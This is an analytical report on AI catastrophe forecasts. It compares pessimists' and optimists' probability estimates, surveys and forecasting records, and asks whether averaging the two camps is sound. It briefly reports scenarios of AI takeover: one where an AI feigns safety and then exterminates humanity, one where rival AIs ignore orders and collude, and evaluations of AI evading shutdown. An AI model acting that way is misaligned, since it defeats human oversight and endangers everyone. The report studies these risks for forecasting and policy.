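# Splitting the difference between AI optimists and pessimists under tail risk

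## What the two camps forecast and what meeting in the middle means

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that kills a large part of humanity or ends human control of the world. Some put the chance at 10% or more within a few years. Others think it is so small that the subject distracts from ordinary problems. Both groups include people with decades in the field, and an outsider who can't check their reasoning may well conclude that the truth lies somewhere between them. Settling halfway like this is called splitting the difference.

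In this report, a pessimist is a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a substantial probability, and an optimist is one who gives it a very low probability. The labels describe only this forecast, so an optimist can still expect AI to cause plenty of harm that falls well short of catastrophe.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Its ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or more than 800 million people at the present population. Forecasters estimated the probability of such a catastrophe from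 any cause and the probability of one directly caused by AI.

They also answered for two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. The bottom row, for experts who assumed neither future, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

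| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The institute says the risk is roughly five times higher if progress is rapid rather than slow. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a disaster could kill 800 million people. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first.

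The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public 35%. The people with the best forecasting records were the most confident of serious trouble, so low forecasts for catastrophe don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

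In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading AI models. At launch, the median probability of a catastrophe of the same size was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' forecasts are higher than the human experts', but lower than those of the people discussed in the next few paragraphs.

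### The pessimists

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. He helped invent training models from human feedback, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the danger of AI taking over within the next six to twelve months. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year on the current path.

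A week earlier, Christiano had given a series of public lectures in Toronto, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. He defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. He hopes governments will step in and make the true figure lower.

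Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes his post. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In November another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, suggested "maybe 20%" for a broader set of outcomes over a shorter period. According to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, he meant the chance that within a year misbehaving AI stops people from going about normal life, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war.

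These numbers measure different things. Hubinger's is for extinction, Christiano's is for loss of control, which people might survive, and Shlegeris's includes a war that AI sets off. They therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the panel's figures, but a careful comparison still shows a gap. Extinction would also kill more than a tenth of humanity, so Hubinger's figure implies at least a 10% chance of the panel's event by about 2036. The median expert gives that event a 2% chance by 2050, even though that allows fourteen more years.

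### The optimists, who come in two kinds

The psychologist Steven Pinker is a prominent voice on the other side. His essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) replies to the blogger Scott Alexander, who, according to Pinker, has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI pretends to be safe and then exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that Alexander's odds make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He distinguishes "AI safety", which he considers sensible to work on, from "AI doom".

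Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in artificial intelligence in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls the fear that AI systems will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He expects "incredibly positive impacts" on life and work, along with near-term risks such as cyberattacks that deserve attention now.

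An optimist's answer of "nonsense" has to be turned into a probability before anyone can average it with 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the nearest thing to an optimist's number. It reports on a 2023 project that brought the two sides together to argue, in which the sceptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%.

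People who think catastrophe is unlikely can still expect quite different things from AI. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the camps from the news agency AFP, describes the "accelerationists", technology investors such as Marc Andreessen who think AI will do society enormous good and oppose regulating it. Other optimists expect much less to happen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to fix problems along the way.

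Accelerationists and people who expect slow change are both optimists, but they have little in common besides a low estimate of the risk. Accelerationists agree with pessimists that very powerful AI is coming soon, but disagree about whether it will go well. People who expect slow change disagree with both groups about how powerful it will be. The two kinds of optimist also stand to lose different amounts from caution, because a two-year delay is a great loss if AI is about to cure diseases and a small one if that was going to take thirty years anyway.

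The panel's experts seem to lean away from expecting slow change, at least in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the first and eighth waves about the size of AI's eventual effect. Among experts who answered both times, the share who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice also rose, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". So the median expert's 5% probability of catastrophe by 2100 comes from a group in which about half expect a very big change.

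### Some terms

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, for how likely something is. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that the thing happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A horse with a 20% chance of winning has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The two scales look alike in the middle but very different near the ends. For example, 0.12% and 1.2% are only about one percentage point apart, but as odds they are roughly 1 to 830 and 1 to 80, about a tenfold difference.

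Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If a $500 bicycle has a one-in-ten chance of being stolen this year, and nothing else can happen to it, the expected loss is $50, although the owner will lose either $500 or nothing. The panel's median forecast for 2050 is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, which gives an expected loss of at least 16 million deaths. This is an average rather than a predicted death toll, since the catastrophe will either not happen or kill at least 800 million.

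Tail risk is the chance of an outcome that is improbable and far worse than the rest. Most kitchen fires ruin a pan, but a very few burn down the house. Similarly, the panel gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of one that kills more than 800 million.

Deep uncertainty means that the parties don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or how actions lead to outcomes. Parents choosing a five-year-old's future profession face it because they can't list the jobs of 2050, let alone give each a probability. Some people who quote probabilities of AI catastrophe think they face it too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and then added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *Artificial General Intelligence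 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which advises US policymakers, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and warns against treating them as "point estimates to optimize around".

### What "the middle" can mean

Some people who reject both camps don't want a position between them. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to the "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption", arguing that it draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Because this objection is to the question itself, no number between 0.12% and 20% would answer it. eNCA's guide does describe "a cautious middle", where it places large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which talk about safety while working to keep regulation light. It places them there because of their behaviour and doesn't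 attribute any particular forecast to them.

At least three different things go by the name of the middle, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

One way to meet in the middle is to take a halfway probability. The ordinary average of the two camps' forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, is just over 10%. Anyone who wants "the middle estimate" has to choose between this midpoint and the panel's median expert forecast, which was 5% by 2100. The panel's figure is about half as high, even though it is for an event that is in one respect easier to bring about, since it requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity rather than an existential catastrophe.

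Meeting in the middle can also mean forecasting a halfway future, in which AI becomes fairly powerful, causes a fair amount of disruption and some bad accidents, and then settles down. This may happen, but the forecast needs its own evidence. It doesn't follow from a halfway probability, because a 10% chance of catastrophe means a one-in-ten chance of the whole catastrophe and a nine-in-ten chance of none. Nor is a forecast cautious just because it falls between two others. A pessimist and an accelerationist both expect AI to be extremely powerful, so they would both reject a forecast of moderately powerful AI.

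A numerical forecast can reveal little about the scenario behind it. Harford gives the example of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still of little use, because the company needed to know whether that computing would take place on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles.

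Meeting in the middle can also mean adopting a halfway policy. Christiano, in the interview with Patel, argues that the leading laboratories should pause further progress on algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. The accelerationists want hardly any regulation. Between these positions are shorter pauses, lighter rules and voluntary promises. People can agree on a halfway policy without sharing a halfway forecast, as legislators often compromise without agreeing on the facts. A halfway forecast also doesn't commit anyone to a halfway policy. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might support a complete pause, or might oppose it because they doubt that it would work.

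### The argument for the middle

Put as a series of steps, the case for splitting the difference runs like this:

1. The two camps are equally extreme.
2. So the best estimate of the probability lies halfway between them.
3. So the best policy is the one that suits that estimate.

Either step can fail on its own. Whether the camps are equally extreme depends on the reference point and the scale, since 20% and 0.12% can look balanced or lopsided depending on whether they are measured in percentage points or in odds. The second step assumes that the two forecasts are about equally informative, but two people can be equally far from the average opinion when only one of them has looked at the evidence.

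The third step goes from a belief to an action, and a probability alone can't settle which action to take. That choice also depends on how bad the outcomes would be and what the precautions would require giving up, and people who agree on 10% may disagree about both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the related point that decision-makers need to know whether experts "diverge about empirical facts, theoretical models, or normative values". An average of the experts' probabilities doesn't show this. Someone who hears "10%" can also easily fall back on the halfway picture, imagining a moderately bad future and choosing a moderate policy to match it, though neither camp has forecast that future.

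## Whether the two camps are equally extreme

People who call both camps extreme rarely say what they are comparing them with. The comparison may be with even odds, the historical record, the range of expert opinion or the most outspoken people in the debate.

### Where to measure from

If the starting point is a 50% chance, someone who says 0.12% is very confident that there will be no catastrophe, and someone equally confident that there will be one would have to say 99.88%. A forecast of 20% is nowhere near that extreme, since it is only as far from 50% as a forecast of 80%.

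Measured by the evidence needed to reach each forecast, the optimists are much more extreme than the pessimists. Suppose independent clues are each twice as likely to turn up in a safe world as in one heading for catastrophe, so that each clue halves the odds of catastrophe. Someone who starts from even odds would need two clues to reach the pessimists' 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and nearly ten to reach the optimists' 0.12% (about 1 to 830).

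But few forecasts should start from even odds. A person who puts her chance of being struck by lightning this year at one in a million is very far from 50%, and she is about right. The distance from 50% shows how much evidence a forecaster needs, but not whether the forecaster has it.

How extreme each camp looks depends on which historical record is used. Humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and no technology has wiped it out, which makes 20% look extreme. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 20% and 0.12% figures, found that pessimists tended to start instead from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI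 will kill everyone or that people will go on living alongside machines smarter than they are.

One of the pessimists in that study said that optimists multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while pessimists multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With four independent conditions at 50% each, the optimists' method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the pessimists' gives about 94%. A forecaster who is unsure about every step can therefore reach a confident forecast in either direction, depending on which list they use.

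Expert opinion gives a third starting point, but the answer depends on which experts are chosen. The table takes its starting points from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel and its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The numbers show how many times larger or smaller each camp's odds are than the starting odds.

| Starting point | Distance to 20% | Distance to 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
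| Even odds (50%) | 4 times | 830 times |
| Median expert, 2026 panel (5%) | 5 times | 44 times |
| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament (3%) | 8 times | 26 times |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament (0.38%) | 66 times | 3 times |

The events differ slightly, since the panel's 5% is for the death of a tenth of humanity and the tournament's figures are for extinction. Even so, measured in odds, the optimists are further from the experts than the pessimists are, but much closer to the superforecasters. Measuring in percentage points can reverse the result: the pessimists are 15 points from the panel's 5%, and the optimists fewer than 5. The camps are equally far in odds only from a starting point of about 1.7%, and in percentage points only from about 10%, so anyone who calls them equally extreme has more or less assumed what the probability is.

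The most extreme forecasts are a poor guide to the middle ground, because the midpoint between them falls outside the gap between the two camps' medians. At the start of the 2023 study, the most extreme optimist gave a probability of one in a billion and the most extreme pessimist gave 65%. Halfway between those in percentage points is about 32%, which is higher than the median pessimist's forecast at the time. Halfway in odds is about 0.004%, which is lower than the median optimist's.

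The scale can change people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was, some in percentages and some in odds. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that the answers in odds were about a million times lower. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and thought it probably mattered less for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions or had already formed a view.

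### The study behind the two figures

Rosenberg and colleagues gathered only 22 people, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven optimists, whom they call "skeptics", were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The eleven pessimists, whom they call "concerned", were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The team began its search for them with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study.

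The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes control but leaves most people alive wouldn't count, although many pessimists fear that outcome.

Participants read background material, wrote out their reasoning, argued online and met opponents on video calls. The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the median optimist's forecast had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median pessimist's from 25% to 20%. Part of this shift came from events outside the study, as GPT-4 had just come out and three of the six pessimists who lowered their forecasts said that policymakers were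 responding better than they had expected.

Stubbornness of this kind is common among researchers. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% said the work had changed beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might bring the camps together. One of the best of some 250 ideas was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pessimist gave this a 25% chance and the median optimist 1%. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical optimist and a typical pessimist by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about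 21.5.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who now says 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than one-in-ten chance of soon saying 1%, because their average expected future forecast would then be above 0.1%. Even an open-minded forecaster can't expect a very low forecast to change much.

The camps agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the optimists gave a 30% chance, and the pessimists 40%, to a broader set of disasters that included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. They disagreed about timing. The median pessimist expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median optimist by 2450. The optimists didn't find their own numbers reassuring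 either, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The optimists in the 2023 study weren't representative even of superforecasters. The team recruited them because they had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster in that tournament gave 0.38%, three times the optimists' final figure in the study, even though extinction alone is a narrower event than the one the study asked about. For the pessimists, the team picked people it expected to say more than 10%. This is a sensible way to find out why people disagree, but it leaves out most of the people in between. The distance between the groups therefore partly reflects the recruitment rules, and the midpoint between them isn't an estimate of expert opinion.

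The two figures are also more than three years old, and opinion about AI has changed since. Between 2025 and 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel raised their expectations of AI's effect, and the superforecasters, who had expected less, moved about twice as far as the experts. This doesn't show that their estimates of extinction have risen, because a person can expect AI to matter as much as electricity and still doubt that it will kill everybody. But it is a good reason not to quote 0.12% as the superforecasters' current estimate.

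### Whether either side has a better record

If one group had forecast much better than the other, its view could deserve more weight even if it looked more extreme. The 2022 tournament partly tested this. From June to October, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

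The experts were an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In 2026, the panel's median expert gave only a 5% chance of a catastrophe of the same size, but the lower figure may reflect a difference in who answered more than any change of mind.

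Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who argued strongly for AI risk made "particularly extreme" long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. The difference between the short-range and long-range forecasts also has a more innocent explanation, since anyone who thinks the danger arrives with superhuman AI will expect a few ordinary years followed by an alarming century. But that doesn't explain why they misjudged other people's opinions.

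By 2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
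|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and kept doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

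On green technology, though, the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also far overestimated how much machinery would be built to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. In these cases the experts had expected more change than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than simply assuming nothing would change.

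So neither group has earned more trust in general, though the experts have earned more on the pace of AI. It's less clear how much that should change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risk. That isn't very surprising, because the camps disagree about more than how soon AI will far surpass people at everything. A forecaster who keeps underestimating AI progress has reason to bring those dates forward. But the camps also disagree about whether AI will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, and a correct forecast of a mathematics score doesn't bear much on any of these. Most of the evidence that people can forecast well comes from political questions spanning two years or less,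 while this question runs to 2100.

### Two pictures of the future

The camps' best-known statements are whole accounts of how the future will go, and it isn't obvious that such accounts have a midpoint.

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander. In it, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research until each generation of systems builds a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group expected this process to begin within two to ten years. The forecast doesn't depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI quickly, because only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces have to use it early. In the worst branch of the scenario, America and China each rely on an AI for defence against the other, and the two AIs ignore their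 orders and make a deal with each other.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change because an AI system's effects lag behind its capabilities. Companies have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. These stages would take time even if AI began to improve its own design, since many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI systems without first making the systems' goals match human goals.

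In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the many attempts to find a position between these two worldviews. They argue that each is coherent and has its own account of cause and effect, so mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

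A forecaster might expect superintelligence in the 2030s but only moderate disruption from it. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that outside obstacles will hold superintelligence back. The AI Futures Project would say that it will get around them, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The forecaster in the middle has to explain why the obstacles would only partly work, and neither account includes a reason for that.

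But the warning doesn't rule out every middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap little, so a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. For example, someone might agree that hospitals and law firms will take decades to change and still think, for separate reasons, that AI systems inside a laboratory will become very hard to control.

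The AI Futures Project wrote its reply before the guide appeared, so it addresses the original essay, not the claim about the middle. Still, the reply gives some reason to think the two views lie roughly on one scale. The group says that the public sees one side as "AI will be slow" and the other as "AI will be fast", and that this is nearly right. Its own forecast has very steep growth but no sudden jumps. If the two sides disagree mostly about speed, intermediate speeds are possible. But the group calls the disagreement about self-improvement "paradigmatic", since systems that kept improving themselves would overturn the other side's judgements about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

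The two sides disagree even about the present. To show how fast AI spreads, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The midpoint, 44%, doesn't describe anything because the surveys measured different things. Finding out how the doctors used chatbots would settle the disagreement.

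Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that readers who want a moderate position may find it in theirs. They compare AI to electricity, and say this counts as a sceptical view only in the "Silicon Valley bubble". They think their expectations about jobs are towards the bolder end of what economists expect. The Forecasting Research Institute panel partly supports them. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect by 2040 will be on the scale of electricity, more than they gave any other level. But they also gave a combined 35% to an effect on the scale of farming or of the rise of humans. The resulting 70% chance of at least an electricity-sized effect by 2040 seems to imply faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since they think the changes will take decades. Their view is therefore moderate about how large the change will be, and rather cautious about when it will come. It can't be placed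 on the scale of catastrophe forecasts, because they don't think anyone can put a meaningful probability on that risk.

### Why the middle appeals

The argument to moderation is the fallacy of concluding that the truth lies between two positions just because people hold both. If one pupil says that 7 × 8 is 56 and another says 70, the answer isn't 63. In 1910, some people feared that the tail of Halley's Comet would poison the Earth, and nothing happened. In early 2020, some people thought the new coronavirus would stay mostly in China, while others correctly expected a pandemic. A forecast of moderate disaster would have been wrong both times. The AI Futures Project uses the coronavirus to argue against dismissing a danger because it is speculative, and acknowledges that the comet scare is a counterexample.

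People are drawn to the middle when they shop, too. A restaurant that sells wine at $30 and $50 can often sell more of the $50 bottle by adding one at $120, because the $50 bottle then looks like a sensible choice between cheap and extravagant. Consumer researchers call this the compromise effect. Choosing the middle option can be reasonable, because a diner who knows nothing about wine may learn something about normal prices from the list. Forecasts can affect an audience in the same way. A forecast of 20% sounds measured next to one of 90% and hysterical next to one of 2%, even though the evidence for it is the same.

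A middle position can still be a sign of good judgement if the person reached it by judging the matter itself rather than by looking for the middle. Suppose someone thinks AI far beyond human ability is 80% likely by 2100, that there is a one-in-four chance such AI would have goals that endanger everyone, and that there is a one-in-four chance people would then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 5%, which falls between the two camps. Each judgement is open to argument, and the person can say which of them would change if METR found an AI system evading shutdown. Because the forecast rests on these judgements, it wouldn't change just because a pessimist became louder.

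There is also better reason to trust the median of a large group than the midpoint between two opposed ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. That median drew on many people the institute had recruited for their expertise or forecasting record, whereas the midpoint between 20% and 0.12% draws on two small groups recruited because they disagreed.

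## When averaging opposed forecasts is the right response

Even if the two camps were equally extreme, the best estimate wouldn't necessarily be halfway between them. The best-developed argument for choosing the midpoint comes from philosophers, who have debated for about twenty years what people should do when they disagree with someone who seems as good a judge as they are.

### Disagreement between equals

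*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) describes five friends who split a restaurant bill equally. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. They have often eaten out together, and when their sums have differed, each has been right about half the time. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider the two answers about equally likely, even if he felt very sure of $43. Two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records are in a similar position if one gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. Christensen advises people to come close to "splitting the difference" when they have excellent reason to think they are as likely as the other person to have made the mistake.

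Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view. It applies to epistemic peers, meaning people who, before thinking a question through, would expect to be equally likely to be right if they disagreed about it. Elga's main argument concerns two friends who watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them is always 70% sure of being right when they disagree. After enough disagreements, she would conclude that she was the better judge, although nobody had ever told her which horses won. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that the friend shouldn't favour her own judgement to begin with.

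The equal weight view doesn't require taking every answer seriously. If the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner can stick with $43. Comparing a share with the total is a much more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. The weight given to the friend's answer should also depend on how reliable she is. Christensen argues that if she is slightly better at arithmetic, the first diner should move slightly more than halfway towards her answer.

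Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one becomes 80% confident of a hypothesis while the other becomes 20% confident. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But suppose the evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely, and the peer at 20% has read it correctly. Kelly finds it implausible that she should move as far as the peer who misread it.

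Kelly adds a case in which two people are both overconfident. Their evidence supports only 30% confidence, but one arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. If they average, they will settle on 80% and think it reasonable, even though they share the same weak evidence. This could happen among AI optimists or among AI pessimists, since agreement between people who have read the same arguments doesn't make those arguments any better.

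Christensen had already answered an earlier version of Kelly's objection. He argued that a diner who learned that seventeen expert calculators all disagreed with his sum would be irrational to stay as confident as before, even if the sum was right. Kelly largely accepts this, and agrees that a mathematician with a correct proof should become less sure of it if she finds that every colleague rejects it. He objects that the equal weight view gives the original evidence no weight at all once other people's opinions are known.

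Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, discusses a milder position, the "Conciliatory View", on which learning of such a disagreement should make people significantly less confident. On this view, both AI camps should revise their forecasts, but not necessarily to the same number.

Kelly allows one case where splitting the difference is reasonable. An outsider who can't see the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people said 80% and 20%, can sensibly say 50%. Many people who split the difference about AI think they are in this position. They know serious people disagree and feel unable to judge the arguments.

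### Whether the AI camps are peers

The diners know from years of shared dinners that they are equally good at sums, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. In the 2023 study, the optimists were mostly proven forecasters and the pessimists were mostly people who knew AI well. Neither kind of person was clearly more accurate overall in the 2022 tournament. An outsider may treat the camps as equals because nothing shows that either is better, but this is a much weaker reason than the diners have.

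The camps knew each other's arguments by the end of the study and still hardly moved. Elga's example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion suggests why this needn't have been mere stubbornness. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even before considering abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. Ann can think Beth clever, honest and well informed without counting her as a peer on this subject.

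Disagreement about AI also involves many connected questions. If a pessimist thinks the optimists are wrong about when AI will surpass people, what goals it might develop and how well governments would respond, the pessimist has no reason to expect them to be right about extinction. The same applies to an optimist assessing the pessimists. In the restaurant case, both diners accept one test of an answer, which is that no share can exceed the total. The AI camps have no similar test, because one side disputes the comparisons that the other finds decisive, such as the one with the fate of less intelligent species.

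Elga's defence helps the optimists and pessimists themselves more than it helps people watching them. If Ann may discount Beth's view because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls, Beth may discount Ann's for the same reason, and an observer with no opinion about souls can't tell which of them to believe. An observer who has opinions about the related AI questions can use them to estimate the risk directly, and so has less need to average the two forecasts.

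### Two averages and two answers

Even if the observer decides to treat the camps equally, that doesn't determine a single number. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that equal treatment requires only that the result be the same whoever made each forecast, and many formulas meet that condition. They think philosophers have overlooked this because so many of the examples philosophers use are symmetrical. For 80% and 20%, or 55% and 45%, any even-handed formula gives 50%. The AI forecasts of 20% and 0.12% aren't symmetrical, so the result depends heavily on the formula.

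Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the probabilities:

(0.20 + 0.0012) / 2 = 0.1006, or 10.06%

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds. For two forecasts, this means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, and 0.12% has odds of about 0.0012:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Dividing 0.0173 by 1.0173 converts the odds back into a probability of about 1.7%. Both methods give the camps equal weight, but one answer is about six times the other, so the middle depends on the scale used for averaging.

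One advantage of linear pooling over logarithmic pooling is that the parts of a forecast still add up to the total. Suppose the pessimists divide their 20% into 10% before 2050 and 10% afterwards, and the optimists divide their 0.12% into 0.02% and 0.10%. The linear averages for the two periods are 5.01% and 5.05%, which add up to 10.06%, the average of the two totals. Logarithmic pooling gives about 0.5% and 1.0% for the two periods, which add up to about 1.5%, but pooling the totals gives 1.7%.

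Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling because its result doesn't depend on whether the observer pools first or the camps update first. Suppose both camps agree that some discovery doubles the odds of catastrophe. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3.4% in either order, while linear pooling gives 18.3% if the observer pools first and 16.8% if the camps update first. Easwaran and colleagues list related problems. A person at 30% who meets one peer at 50% and then another at 80%, averaging each time, ends at 60%, but in the opposite order she ends at 52.5%.

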